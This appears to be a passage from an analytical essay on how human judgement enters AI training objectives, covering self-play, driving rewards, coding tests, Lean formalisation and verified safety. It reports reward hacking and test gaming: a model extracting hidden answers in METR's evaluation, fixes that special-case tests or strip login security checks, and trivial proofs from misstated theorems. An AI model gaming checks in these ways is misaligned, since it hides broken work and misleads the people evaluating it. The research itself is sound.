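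The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For example, the proposer gets 0.75 for a problem that the solver answers correctly in 2 of 8 attempts. Like the reward for surprise, this reward favours what the model has not yet mastered, but it is 0 for problems the solver never gets right.

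This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1. Its combined average for coding and mathematics beat the previous best among comparable models by 1.8 points, even though some of those had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. The models were small, and the scores matter less now than the fact that the method used no such examples.

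"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The designers still chose:

- a base model that had already gone through pre-training;
- Python as the environment, and the three types of problem;
- the reward for each role, with penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting;
- the prompts, including an instruction to propose problems unlike earlier ones;
- a list of forbidden software packages, and a rule that a program must give the same output when run twice;
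- one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, which the researchers say was optional;
- the benchmarks that decided whether the result counted as an improvement.

One of these human choices, the use of three types of problem, mattered more in this test than teaching the model to choose good problems. The overall average fell from 46.8 to 43.3 when the researchers kept only the output-prediction problems, but only to 45.4 when they stopped training the proposer and just prompted it for problems.

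The base model mattered most. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared trained models with their base models by giving each many attempts at the same problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the advantage disappeared with many, which suggests that training made the models more reliable at finding solutions the base models could already find. They also argue formally that the method cannot take a model beyond what its base model could produce. They tested only two model sizes, the larger with 7 billion parameters.

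This complicates Shah's claim about tasks. Python problems are near the top of the table and the feedback came from a machine, so we would expect very little human modelling from either the task or the feedback. But the model had already learned a lot about people in pre-training. Zhao and colleagues report that a version built on Meta's Llama model once wrote, while working on a problem, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage doesn't prove that the model had a plan, but nothing in the objective mentioned humans, so the most likely source is Llama's pre-training text.

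Attempts to extend the method have had trouble sustaining progress. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a study which found that such training collapses by default if designers fail to control what enters the training set or to tie the reward to something real. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes the problem to a "diversity illusion", in which new problems look different but exercise the same skills. Some remedies reintroduce human input. According to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), a method called R-Few gives the proposer a small pool of human-labelled examples. This lets progress continue for longer, but it also pulls the problems towards the topics people selected. Another method, SPICE, draws its questions from passages in a collection of documents.

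### Starting without human text

Cowsik and colleagues removed the pre-trained model as well and began with two networks whose parameters were random. One writes programs in a minimal programming language that can, in principle, express any computation, and the other learns to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. The program writer is rewarded for output that would push the predictor further in the direction it has recently been learning. They first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but the program writer could have earned that reward by adding random bytes, which is the television problem again.

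They then tested the predictor on English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which had been in its training data. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more computation. This result makes it harder to argue that general learning has to start from human writing, though it is an early proof of concept, and predicting the next byte of a melody is far from doing science. Kumar and Garrabrant had guessed that a system trained in an automatically generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. A stream of computer-generated bytes is an extreme version of such a world.

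A little human information still got in. Cowsik and colleagues chose training settings by checking which gave the best predictions on web text and DNA, and they acknowledge "limited leakage" from this. The leakage is small because they tuned only four main settings. If each had 8 values, the choice could carry at most 4 × log₂ 8 = 12 bits for each model size. They also chose the reward after trying several at small scale.

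### How often human information enters

Choosing a task uses information about what people want, but it does not by itself put a model of humans in the objective. A system can play games, prove theorems or predict protein structures without representing the preference that led people to choose those tasks. Transit is a mixed case, and marketing requires a model of humans because the task is to predict people.

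Even for the first group, designers rarely make the choice only once. They train a system, look at the results, change the task or the reward, and train again. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls this outer-loop optimisation and warns that it favours systems whose output gets past human checks, including output that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant consider it a weaker pressure than training directly on a human model, because it operates less often. Keeping the best of 16 versions passes on at most 4 bits of human judgement, while 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers can pass on up to 100,000 bits. Someone who claims to have chosen a human-independent task should therefore be able to say how many versions they tried and why they kept the last one.

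## Writing the reward by hand

After choosing a task, a designer still has to turn it into numbers. This is easy for chess because the rules define a win. Most useful work has several outcomes that matter to different degrees, and a hand-written reward has to set how much of one makes up for how much of another. Driving is a good example because a self-driving car deals mostly with roads, speeds and distances, so a designer might hope to write its reward in those terms alone.

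Suppose the car gets 1 point for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −c for a crash. If a drive ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise arrives, its average score is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × c = 1 − p(1 + c).

Driving beats staying parked whenever p is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 10, driving is the better choice as long as the car crashes on fewer than 1 drive in 11. A designer who wants to accept at most one crash in 100,000 drives has to set c to 99,999.

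An engineer can calculate the force of an impact and the price of a new bumper, but c, the number of arrivals that makes up for a crash, depends on how much risk people will accept to get somewhere. Leaving crashes out of the reward is still a choice of c, because it sets c to 0, and driving then beats staying parked unless a crash is certain. Like the 500-metre limit on walks to a stop, c is information about people that the car can use without a model of them.

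### What published driving rewards accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and devised eight checks for reward functions, which a reader can mostly carry out on paper. The first four detect definite flaws: rewarding behaviour instead of outcomes, ranking a worse drive above a better one, tolerating too much risk, and leaving loopholes. The other four detect warning signs, such as an outcome that the reward omits or counts twice. Most or all of the reward functions they tested failed each of the first three checks.

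The ranking check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nobody would dispute that the crash is worse. Knox and colleagues could estimate both scores for nine reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher. One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other projects also used. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points if the crash destroys it, which is as much as it earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Driving half a kilometre and then crashing scores about 501, while staying parked scores 0.

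The risk check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same, as in the calculation above. One of the two remaining rewards, for crossing an intersection, closely resembles that example. It gave 1 point for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1, a successful turn scores 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Driving therefore scores better than waiting if the car crashes on fewer than about 1 drive in 6. Without the time penalty, the limit would be 1 in 11, so this small penalty nearly doubles the crash rate at which driving still scores better.

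Knox and colleagues converted these limits into distances, which makes it possible to compare them with human drivers.

| Driver or reward | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Reward for crossing an intersection | 0.11 |
| Strictest of the nine rewards | 1.02 |
| US drivers aged 16–17, drunk (rough estimate) | about 3,000 |
| US drivers aged 16–17 | about 112,000 |
| US drivers aged 50–59 | about 511,000 |

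The last two rows are converted from figures in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which gives 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles for the younger group and 315 for the older one. For drunk teenagers, Knox and colleagues assumed 37 times the usual risk. They concluded that a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would be acceptable under even the strictest reward. Dividing the figures in the table gives a ratio closer to 3,000.

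The comparison is rough. The human figures include only crashes that the police recorded, while a simulator can count every bump. Knox and colleagues also had to assume route lengths for several projects, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which they say nobody should judge by real-road standards. But these problems are far too small to explain a gap of about 100,000 times between the strictest reward and an ordinary teenage driver.

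The designers may have had a practical reason for their small penalties. A system that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that can already drive a little, or raising the penalty in stages until it reaches the value people want. The designers might therefore have chosen −10 to help the system learn, rather than to reflect how bad a crash is. But if the penalty stays at −10 throughout training, the system will still learn to act as if a crash were only that bad.

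These results partly support the case for written input. Knox and colleagues found the faults by arithmetic, without training a car. That would be much harder if the reward were stored in a network's parameters. But the faulty rewards had already passed peer review, and only 1 of the 10 publications they studied most closely described its training problem completely. They had to ask the authors about the other nine. Written input therefore protects people only if someone publishes it in full and works out what it implies.

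### Where the numbers come from

In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward depended on how the car drove as well as what the drive achieved. The designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes or turning the wheel. Researchers call this reward shaping, and it helps because a car that gets points only on arrival may need a very long time to discover what earns them. Each of these terms is a rule of thumb about good driving, with exceptions that the designer knows but the formula leaves out. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

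Some ways of adding shaping terms provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but they require the designer to write down the true reward separately. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the projects that used shaping, and none explicitly separated the true reward from the shaping terms. A reader of such a reward can't tell which numbers represent what people want and which were added to guide learning.

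All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their weights had used trial and error. They adjusted the weights until they were satisfied with how the car drove, which is a case of the outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant warn about. The published formula gives the final weights but not the judgements behind them. If it deducts 0.25 points for a lane change, that may be because deducting 0.5 made the car drive too cautiously in one simulator.

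Even when an outcome looks purely physical, its value depends on what people want. A designer could measure progress as the share of the route the car has covered. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both get the same progress score, but the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes. How bad it is to stop short also depends on why the passenger is travelling, since someone going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just want a snack.

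Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add them up without inventing weights. Governments do this for the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per "statistical life", which converts small reductions in risk into dollars. If a trip is worth $20 to a passenger and we count only fatal crashes, then c = 11,600,000 / 20 = 580,000, and the car should drive whenever the risk of a death is below about 1 in 580,000.

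That limit is less strict than it sounds. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, US drivers in their fifties are involved in 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1 per 8 million 10-mile trips. A car roughly 14 times as dangerous as a middle-aged driver would therefore meet the limit, because the calculation compares driving only with staying at home. Most passengers would presumably compare the car with a human driver. Someone has to choose between these comparisons, and the choice changes the acceptable risk by more than a factor of ten.

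The money approach still takes the human modelling out of the car, as Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, and leaves it to the economists who study what people will pay to be safer.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A system could also treat the written reward as evidence of what its author wanted instead of taking it literally, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes. In the paper's example, an engineer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt on its way to a target, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, for which her reward gives no sensible value, and if it follows the reward literally it may walk in.

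The method starts from an assumption about how people write rewards, which is that they tend to choose ones that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In simplified notation,

P(the author writes r) ∝ exp(β × V(r)).

V(r) is how well a robot following r would behave in the training environment, by the author's true standards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how reliably the author picks a good reward. If the author has only two rewards to choose from and β is 1, this becomes the formula that reward models use to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. If β is 0, the author picks at random, so the written reward is no evidence of what the author wants.

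The robot uses this formula to infer the author's standards from the written reward. It considers many possible sets of standards and gives more weight to those that make the written reward a likely choice. There was no lava in the training environment, so an author who dreads lava and an author who doesn't mind it could have written the same reward, and the robot can't tell how bad lava is. It plans for the worst case among the standards it considers plausible, so it goes around the lava.

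Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. When the robot could sense each type of terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava. It also handled a version of reward hacking in which some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, by heading for a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The method still worked well when the reward applied directly to the readings. It worked much less well when a classifier first sorted squares into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

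This approach puts a human model in the objective. The formula predicts what a person will do, and it requires assumptions about which situations the reward's author had in mind and how she expected the robot to respond to her reward. But the model is tiny. It covers one decision by one person and fits on one line, and readers can dispute it. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation applies much less to this model than to a network trained on 100,000 human ratings.

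The experiments did not test whether the formula describes how people write rewards, because the researchers generated the written rewards themselves. They also admit that they used a simple model of error, which leaves out systematic mistakes. If every engineer forgets the same hazard, or copies a penalty from an earlier paper, using the formula to interpret the number gives the wrong answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the assumption that the designer knows the true reward implicitly and comes close to choosing the best written version of it. The driving survey gives this assumption some support, because the eight teams adjusted their rewards until they liked the behaviour in training.

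The same reasoning could apply to the penalty of 10 for a crash. If the training roads rarely forced a choice between a small risk and staying parked, an author who meant 99,999 might have written 10 and never noticed the difference. A cautious car would have to allow for both penalties and plan for the harsher one, so it might never leave the garage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that a robot avoiding everything unfamiliar would also avoid what they call "a giant pot of gold", and they expect that it will need to go back to the designer with questions. The answers would add human information about situations the original reward did not cover.

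*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a similar position. It defines the true reward as the designer's preferences over outcomes, assumes they are too complex to write down exactly, and treats whatever the system optimises as a proxy. This description fits the driving rewards well, but it fits chess badly because the one-line reward for winning fully specifies the goal.

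### Rewards computed by tests

In programming, designers can avoid weights such as c by basing the reward on tests. A test is a short program that runs the new code on a chosen input and checks the result. The system gets a reward of 1 if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Someone still has to choose the inputs and the expected results. Tests also cover only a sample of cases, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover all of them.

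The best evidence on how well such tests match what people meant comes from benchmarks, sets of problems used to measure AI systems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, a system reads a description of a bug or missing feature and writes code, which is then run against hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after engineers had screened the problems for unfair tests.

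OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent. Since OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty problems alone make up about 16 per cent of the 500.

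The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, often because the project's developers had fixed several problems at once.

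A system can pass tests like these if it knows what the developers did. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had worked out one unstated requirement by recalling the project's release notes. The tests don't mention human preferences, but in such a case a system has an advantage if it knows the habits and history of a particular group of people.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final check by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, found 249. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions left out requirements or were misleading. Other tests were lenient enough to pass an incomplete solution. The engineers chose leniency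 as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the pipeline. OpenAI says some tests were too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change and never meant them as a general standard. Each change followed a long discussion, which contained much of what people wanted.

Human judgement also enters when someone has to decide whether a passing score counts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR got three estimates from the same runs:

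- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure;
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considers none of these figures robust, and the 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The figures differ because of the definition of cheating, which for METR includes any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task disallows. Applying that definition requires knowing what a task's designers expected, information the automatic score lacked.

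### Tests that decide what a model learns

OpenAI's and METR's figures are all evaluation scores. A faulty benchmark misleads the people who read the results but does not change the model. Faulty tests do more damage in training, where they determine which behaviour the model learns, and some direct evidence now supports this.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers trained it to imitate 5,016 attempts at fixing bugs, each kept because it passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes that differed from the reference solution and compared each fix's results with the reference solution's. In 19.4 per cent of cases, they gave different answers on an input that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as items in a different order, but a reviewing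 model judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 fixes to be wrong even though they had passed the tests. The figure for a second training set, R2E-Gym, was 5.4 per cent.

One of the wrong fixes made an exception for the exact path the test checked. Another detected the random numbers the test would generate and looked up the answers in a table. A third removed security checks from a login service, and the tests evidently did not cover them. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's fix followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, so even the reference was an imperfect record of what people had asked for.

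These rates are uncertain. All of Rajan's reviewers were language models, and two of them disagreed often enough that the rate of wrong fixes in the first set could be from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. The model also learned by imitating finished attempts. The share of wrong solutions might be higher in reinforcement learning, where a system can find gaps in the tests for itself. Rajan does not claim that the faulty fixes made the model worse, and mentions an experiment in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points.

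The quality of a set of tests also depends on the system being tested. Rajan asked two models to write fixes that would pass the same tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified problems without solving the problems. Claude Sonnet 4 did this for 22.4 per cent of the problems, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8 per cent on average. Checking a written reward against today's model therefore doesn't show that it will work for the next one.

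*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes this work during reinforcement learning. Its developers audited their training environments before the run, and during it they continued the audit by looking at what the AI agents did. They made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. Some environments gave away the answer. One included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the real fix in the project's history, where an agent could look it up. Others set impossible tasks, including problems with no description at all. The report does not give a separate count of fixes to the reward itself. But even with automatic scoring, people had to look at behaviour that scored well, decide that it was not what they had meant, and write that down.

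The time this work took gives a rough idea of how much human information the original tests lacked. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in a second version. This took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version and still found wrong solutions that passed for 23 of them. An AI attacker given 61 science tasks could not cheat on any, although Rajan found that their graders were loose in another way. One likely reason for the difference is that the right answer in science, unlike the right fix to a program, does not depend on what users and developers wanted.

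## Writing a formal specification and checking that it says what was meant

A machine-checked proof covers every case that a formal specification describes, but the designer still has to write the specification, and someone has to judge whether it matches what people wanted. The difficulty of this is easiest to see in mathematics, because the subject has so little to do with people.

### What a proof checker guarantees

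Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. To pose a problem, someone writes the theorem and puts the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. An AI system replaces the placeholder with a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and a short list of axioms. Engineers can turn this into a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

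If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms. This guarantee has small gaps. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, mentions an exploitable kernel bug that programmers have since fixed. The project uses extra tools to catch proofs that succeed by changing a definition the theorem relies on. Programmers can close gaps like these without knowing what mathematicians want.

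But no improvement to the kernel will let it check whether a specification says what the writer meant. In Lean, 1 / 2 * 2 equals 1 if the numbers are fractions but 0 if they are natural numbers, because division of natural numbers rounds down. A correct proof about one kind of number is useless to someone who meant the other.

Getting from a question to a trustworthy answer takes four steps, and only the third can do without human judgement:

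1. Someone chooses a question worth answering and puts it into ordinary language.
2. A person or a language model translates the question into Lean, choosing definitions and spelling out conditions that mathematicians usually leave unsaid.
3. A system searches for a proof, and the kernel checks it.
4. A person reads the formal statement and decides whether it asks the original question.

Some questions require an answer as well as a proof. If the question is "Which numbers have property P?", the reply "the numbers that have property P" is easy to prove correct but gives no information. *Formal Conjectures* therefore keeps the answer separate from the proof and leaves mathematicians, or AI systems capable of mathematical reasoning, to judge whether the answer is meaningful.

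### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, to prove problem 124 in Lean. The problem is whether, given several whole numbers as bases, every sufficiently large number is a sum of their powers, using each power of each base at most once. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 = 9 + 4 + 7. Erdős posed two versions of the problem, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states both in Lean.

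| | Version Aristotle proved | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Erdős alone, 1997 | Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, 1996 |
| Bases d | Whole numbers of at least 3, with the sum of 1/(d − 1) at least 1 | The same, and no factor common to all of them |
| Powers allowed | 1, d, d², d³ and so on | Only dᵏ and above, for a fixed k of at least 1 |
| Question | Is every sufficiently large number a sum of these powers? | The same |

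The versions look alike, but the first lets every base contribute a 1, which makes the problem easy. Brown's criterion applies to any list of numbers in increasing order that starts with 1. If no entry exceeds the total of the entries before it by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of entries. For any entry N in the list of allowed powers, the powers of a base d that are smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). The sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases is at least 1, so the entries before N total at least N − 1, which satisfies the criterion.

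The harder version excludes the smallest powers of each base. Each base's total can then fall short by a fixed amount, so the argument no longer works. The condition about common factors also matters in this version, because if all the bases were even, their powers would be even and could never add up to an odd number.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from Brown's criterion. Bloom was less sure about the omission. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, he confirmed that Aristotle had proved something Erdős really asked, but said it was about as hard as a competition problem. He speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument,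 and Bloom took this as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

The Lean theorem therefore matched a published question, and any mistake was in how that question expressed what Erdős meant. Comparing the code with the 1997 text would not have revealed it. People found the difference because they knew the earlier paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had asked for this kind of check before anyone got excited, because he suspected a problem with the formal statement. The statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

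Problem 480 is a plainer failure. Baez, who writes about mathematics online, reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. Alexeev guarded against this with problem 367. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, he had Aristotle complete the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand.

Problem 728 shows how much a missing limit can matter. The original wording asked whether, for any positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that

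a + b > n + C log n, and a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

Here a! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to a. If ε is less than 1, setting b equal to n makes both products a! n!, so one divides the other, and any large enough a completes the solution. The corrected statement in *Formal Conjectures* considers only small ε and adds an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, where C′ is any number greater than C. This rules out b = n when n is large, because a would have to be both greater than εn and less than C′ log n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that Aristotle, working from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro, produced a formal proof in January 2026. It calls this the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found in the literature.

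### How often formal statements are wrong

*Formal Conjectures* reports correcting 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. In about 87 per cent of them, the original question was clear but the translation into Lean was wrong. For instance, one definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are all 0, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. Another 8 per cent of the errors came from unstated conventions in the source. In only about 5 per cent, the source's wording did not match what its author intended, as in problem 728.

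These shares are encouraging for written input, because a Lean expert can repair most translation errors without guessing what anyone wanted. But they include only the errors people caught, and a faulty source is harder to recognise than a translation error, since the reader has to know the field well enough to doubt a published question.

An audit gives a better idea of how many errors remain. *Formal Conjectures* reports that checks of a fixed set of 100 statements, none of them open problems, found 14 unfaithful. Of these, 7 were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, 4 were impossible to prove as written, and 3 were weaker than intended. The 14 per cent is a minimum. People wrote the early statements by hand, later contributors mostly used AI tools, and human reviewers checked the contributions, so the figure is not the error rate of automatic translation.

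*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that language models of the time, working alone, translated 25.3 per cent of a sample of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle, another proof language. This much-cited figure is a poor guide to present models, but it shows why nobody could simply hand step 2 over to a language model.

Even when few formal statements are faulty, they can make up a large share of the ones a system proves. Suppose 3 per cent of 1,000 open problems are easy only because they were misstated, and a system can prove all of those but only 1 per cent of the rest. It will produce about 40 proofs, 30 of them of the wrong theorem. When the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect what automated provers have proved or disproved, they mainly find faulty statements. They now run provers on new contributions so that a suspiciously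 easy proof reveals a mistake before anyone relies on the statement.

They also encourage contributors to prove small facts about each new definition. One such test for the polynomial definition would have been to prove that x + 1, whose two coefficients are both 1, satisfies it. More than a third of the collection consists of such tests and supporting results.

Reviewers also use language models to compare the formal statements with their sources. This is useful, but it brings back some of the human modeling the designer hoped to avoid. A model can detect that an author meant "for sufficiently large n" only if it represents how mathematicians write and what they leave out. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's doubt about automating specification without human models, since language models are trained on human text. The damage is limited as long as a person makes the final decision and other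 people can read the statement.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Readers had to check the arguments for the rest themselves.

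OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two derived manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting some of the claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Formalisation prevents this kind of error, because a kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the more than half that lack a Lean proof.

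The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the unformalised results, because experts had had only a day to read them. A Lean proof doesn't settle every doubt either. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, no machine has checked the proof in the paper.

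The formal statement of the Navier–Stokes result is easier to trust. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the statement already in the collection, changing only notation and other technical details. People outside OpenAI could therefore review the theorem statement separately from the model's proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a weaker arrangement. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument. If the model also writes the theorem statement, any misunderstanding it has of the problem can enter both the manuscript and the Lean code. The kernel would accept the code, and only a careful human reader could find the mistake. Someone judging a claim to have a formal objective should ask who wrote the statement, and whether they wrote it before the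 system began looking for a proof.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

Outside mathematics, a specification has to describe something physical. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for giving AI systems mathematical guarantees about their effects. It has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
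- a **safety specification**, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check.

The verifier needs no information about people because it works like a proof checker, with the world model among its assumptions. The safety specification always contains human information, since somebody has to decide what is acceptable, but this can be as little as a single number. How much the world model must contain about people depends on what the system does. For a sealed chemical reactor's controller, it may need to cover only chemistry and engineering, but for traffic lights it must also cover how drivers behave.

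A drug-dosing system falls between these. Suppose its designers write this specification: "Among patients whose doses the system sets, no more than 1 in 100,000 may die from the drug within 30 days of a dose." Somebody has to define each part of it before a verifier can use it.

| Part of the specification | Model needed | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| The patients | How bodies differ in weight, age and kidney function | Who may receive the drug |
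| A dose | Whether people take what the system prescribes | Whether the system answers for doses taken wrongly |
| Death from the drug | How the amount in the blood affects the risk of death | How to count a death with several causes |
| Within 30 days | None | The length of the period |
| 1 in 100,000 | None | How much risk is acceptable |

A small calculation shows why the models matter. Suppose researchers have found that the risk stays within the limit as long as the drug never exceeds 4.5 milligrams per litre of blood. Each dose adds 2 milligrams per litre, patients take one every 8 hours, and the body removes half of the drug in that time. The level climbs over the first few doses, then settles into a cycle between 2 just before each dose and 4 just after. A verifier can prove that the level never exceeds 4.5.

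The proof assumes healthy kidneys. A patient whose body needs 16 hours to remove half the drug would reach about 6.8. The proof also assumes that patients follow the schedule. Someone who forgets a dose will be down to 1 by the next one, and if they take two doses to catch up, the level jumps to 5. In both cases the verifier made no mistake, but the world model left out a fact about people, so the proof doesn't apply to these patients.

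These two omissions are different for someone trying to avoid human models. A model of who forgets their medicine, and what they do next, is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, but a model of kidneys isn't. It predicts how fast a chemical leaves the blood, contains nothing about what patients want or approve of, and wouldn't help deceive them.

The designers can often replace the behavioural model with a cautious assumption. They could assume that any patient might double a dose after missing one, and cut every dose by a fifth. The usual peak then falls to 3.2 and the peak after a double dose to 4, which is within the limit for patients with healthy kidneys. The system doesn't have to predict who will forget. But every patient receives less of the drug, including those who never miss a dose and might have needed the full amount. Shah's point that avoiding human models reduces performance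 applies here, and the designers can calculate by how much.

Another weakness of the specification, which no world model can fix, is that a system that never prescribes the drug meets it perfectly. If the illness kills people who go untreated, the designers could close this loophole by counting all deaths among the patients, not only deaths from the drug. The verifier would work equally well with either wording, so the designers have to choose between them.

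### Objections to guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees from formal verification will remain weak for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Engineers can describe some machines well, but nobody has a model of the human body, let alone of a society, accurate enough to support strong guarantees. Such guarantees would also require precise data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular patient's kidneys.

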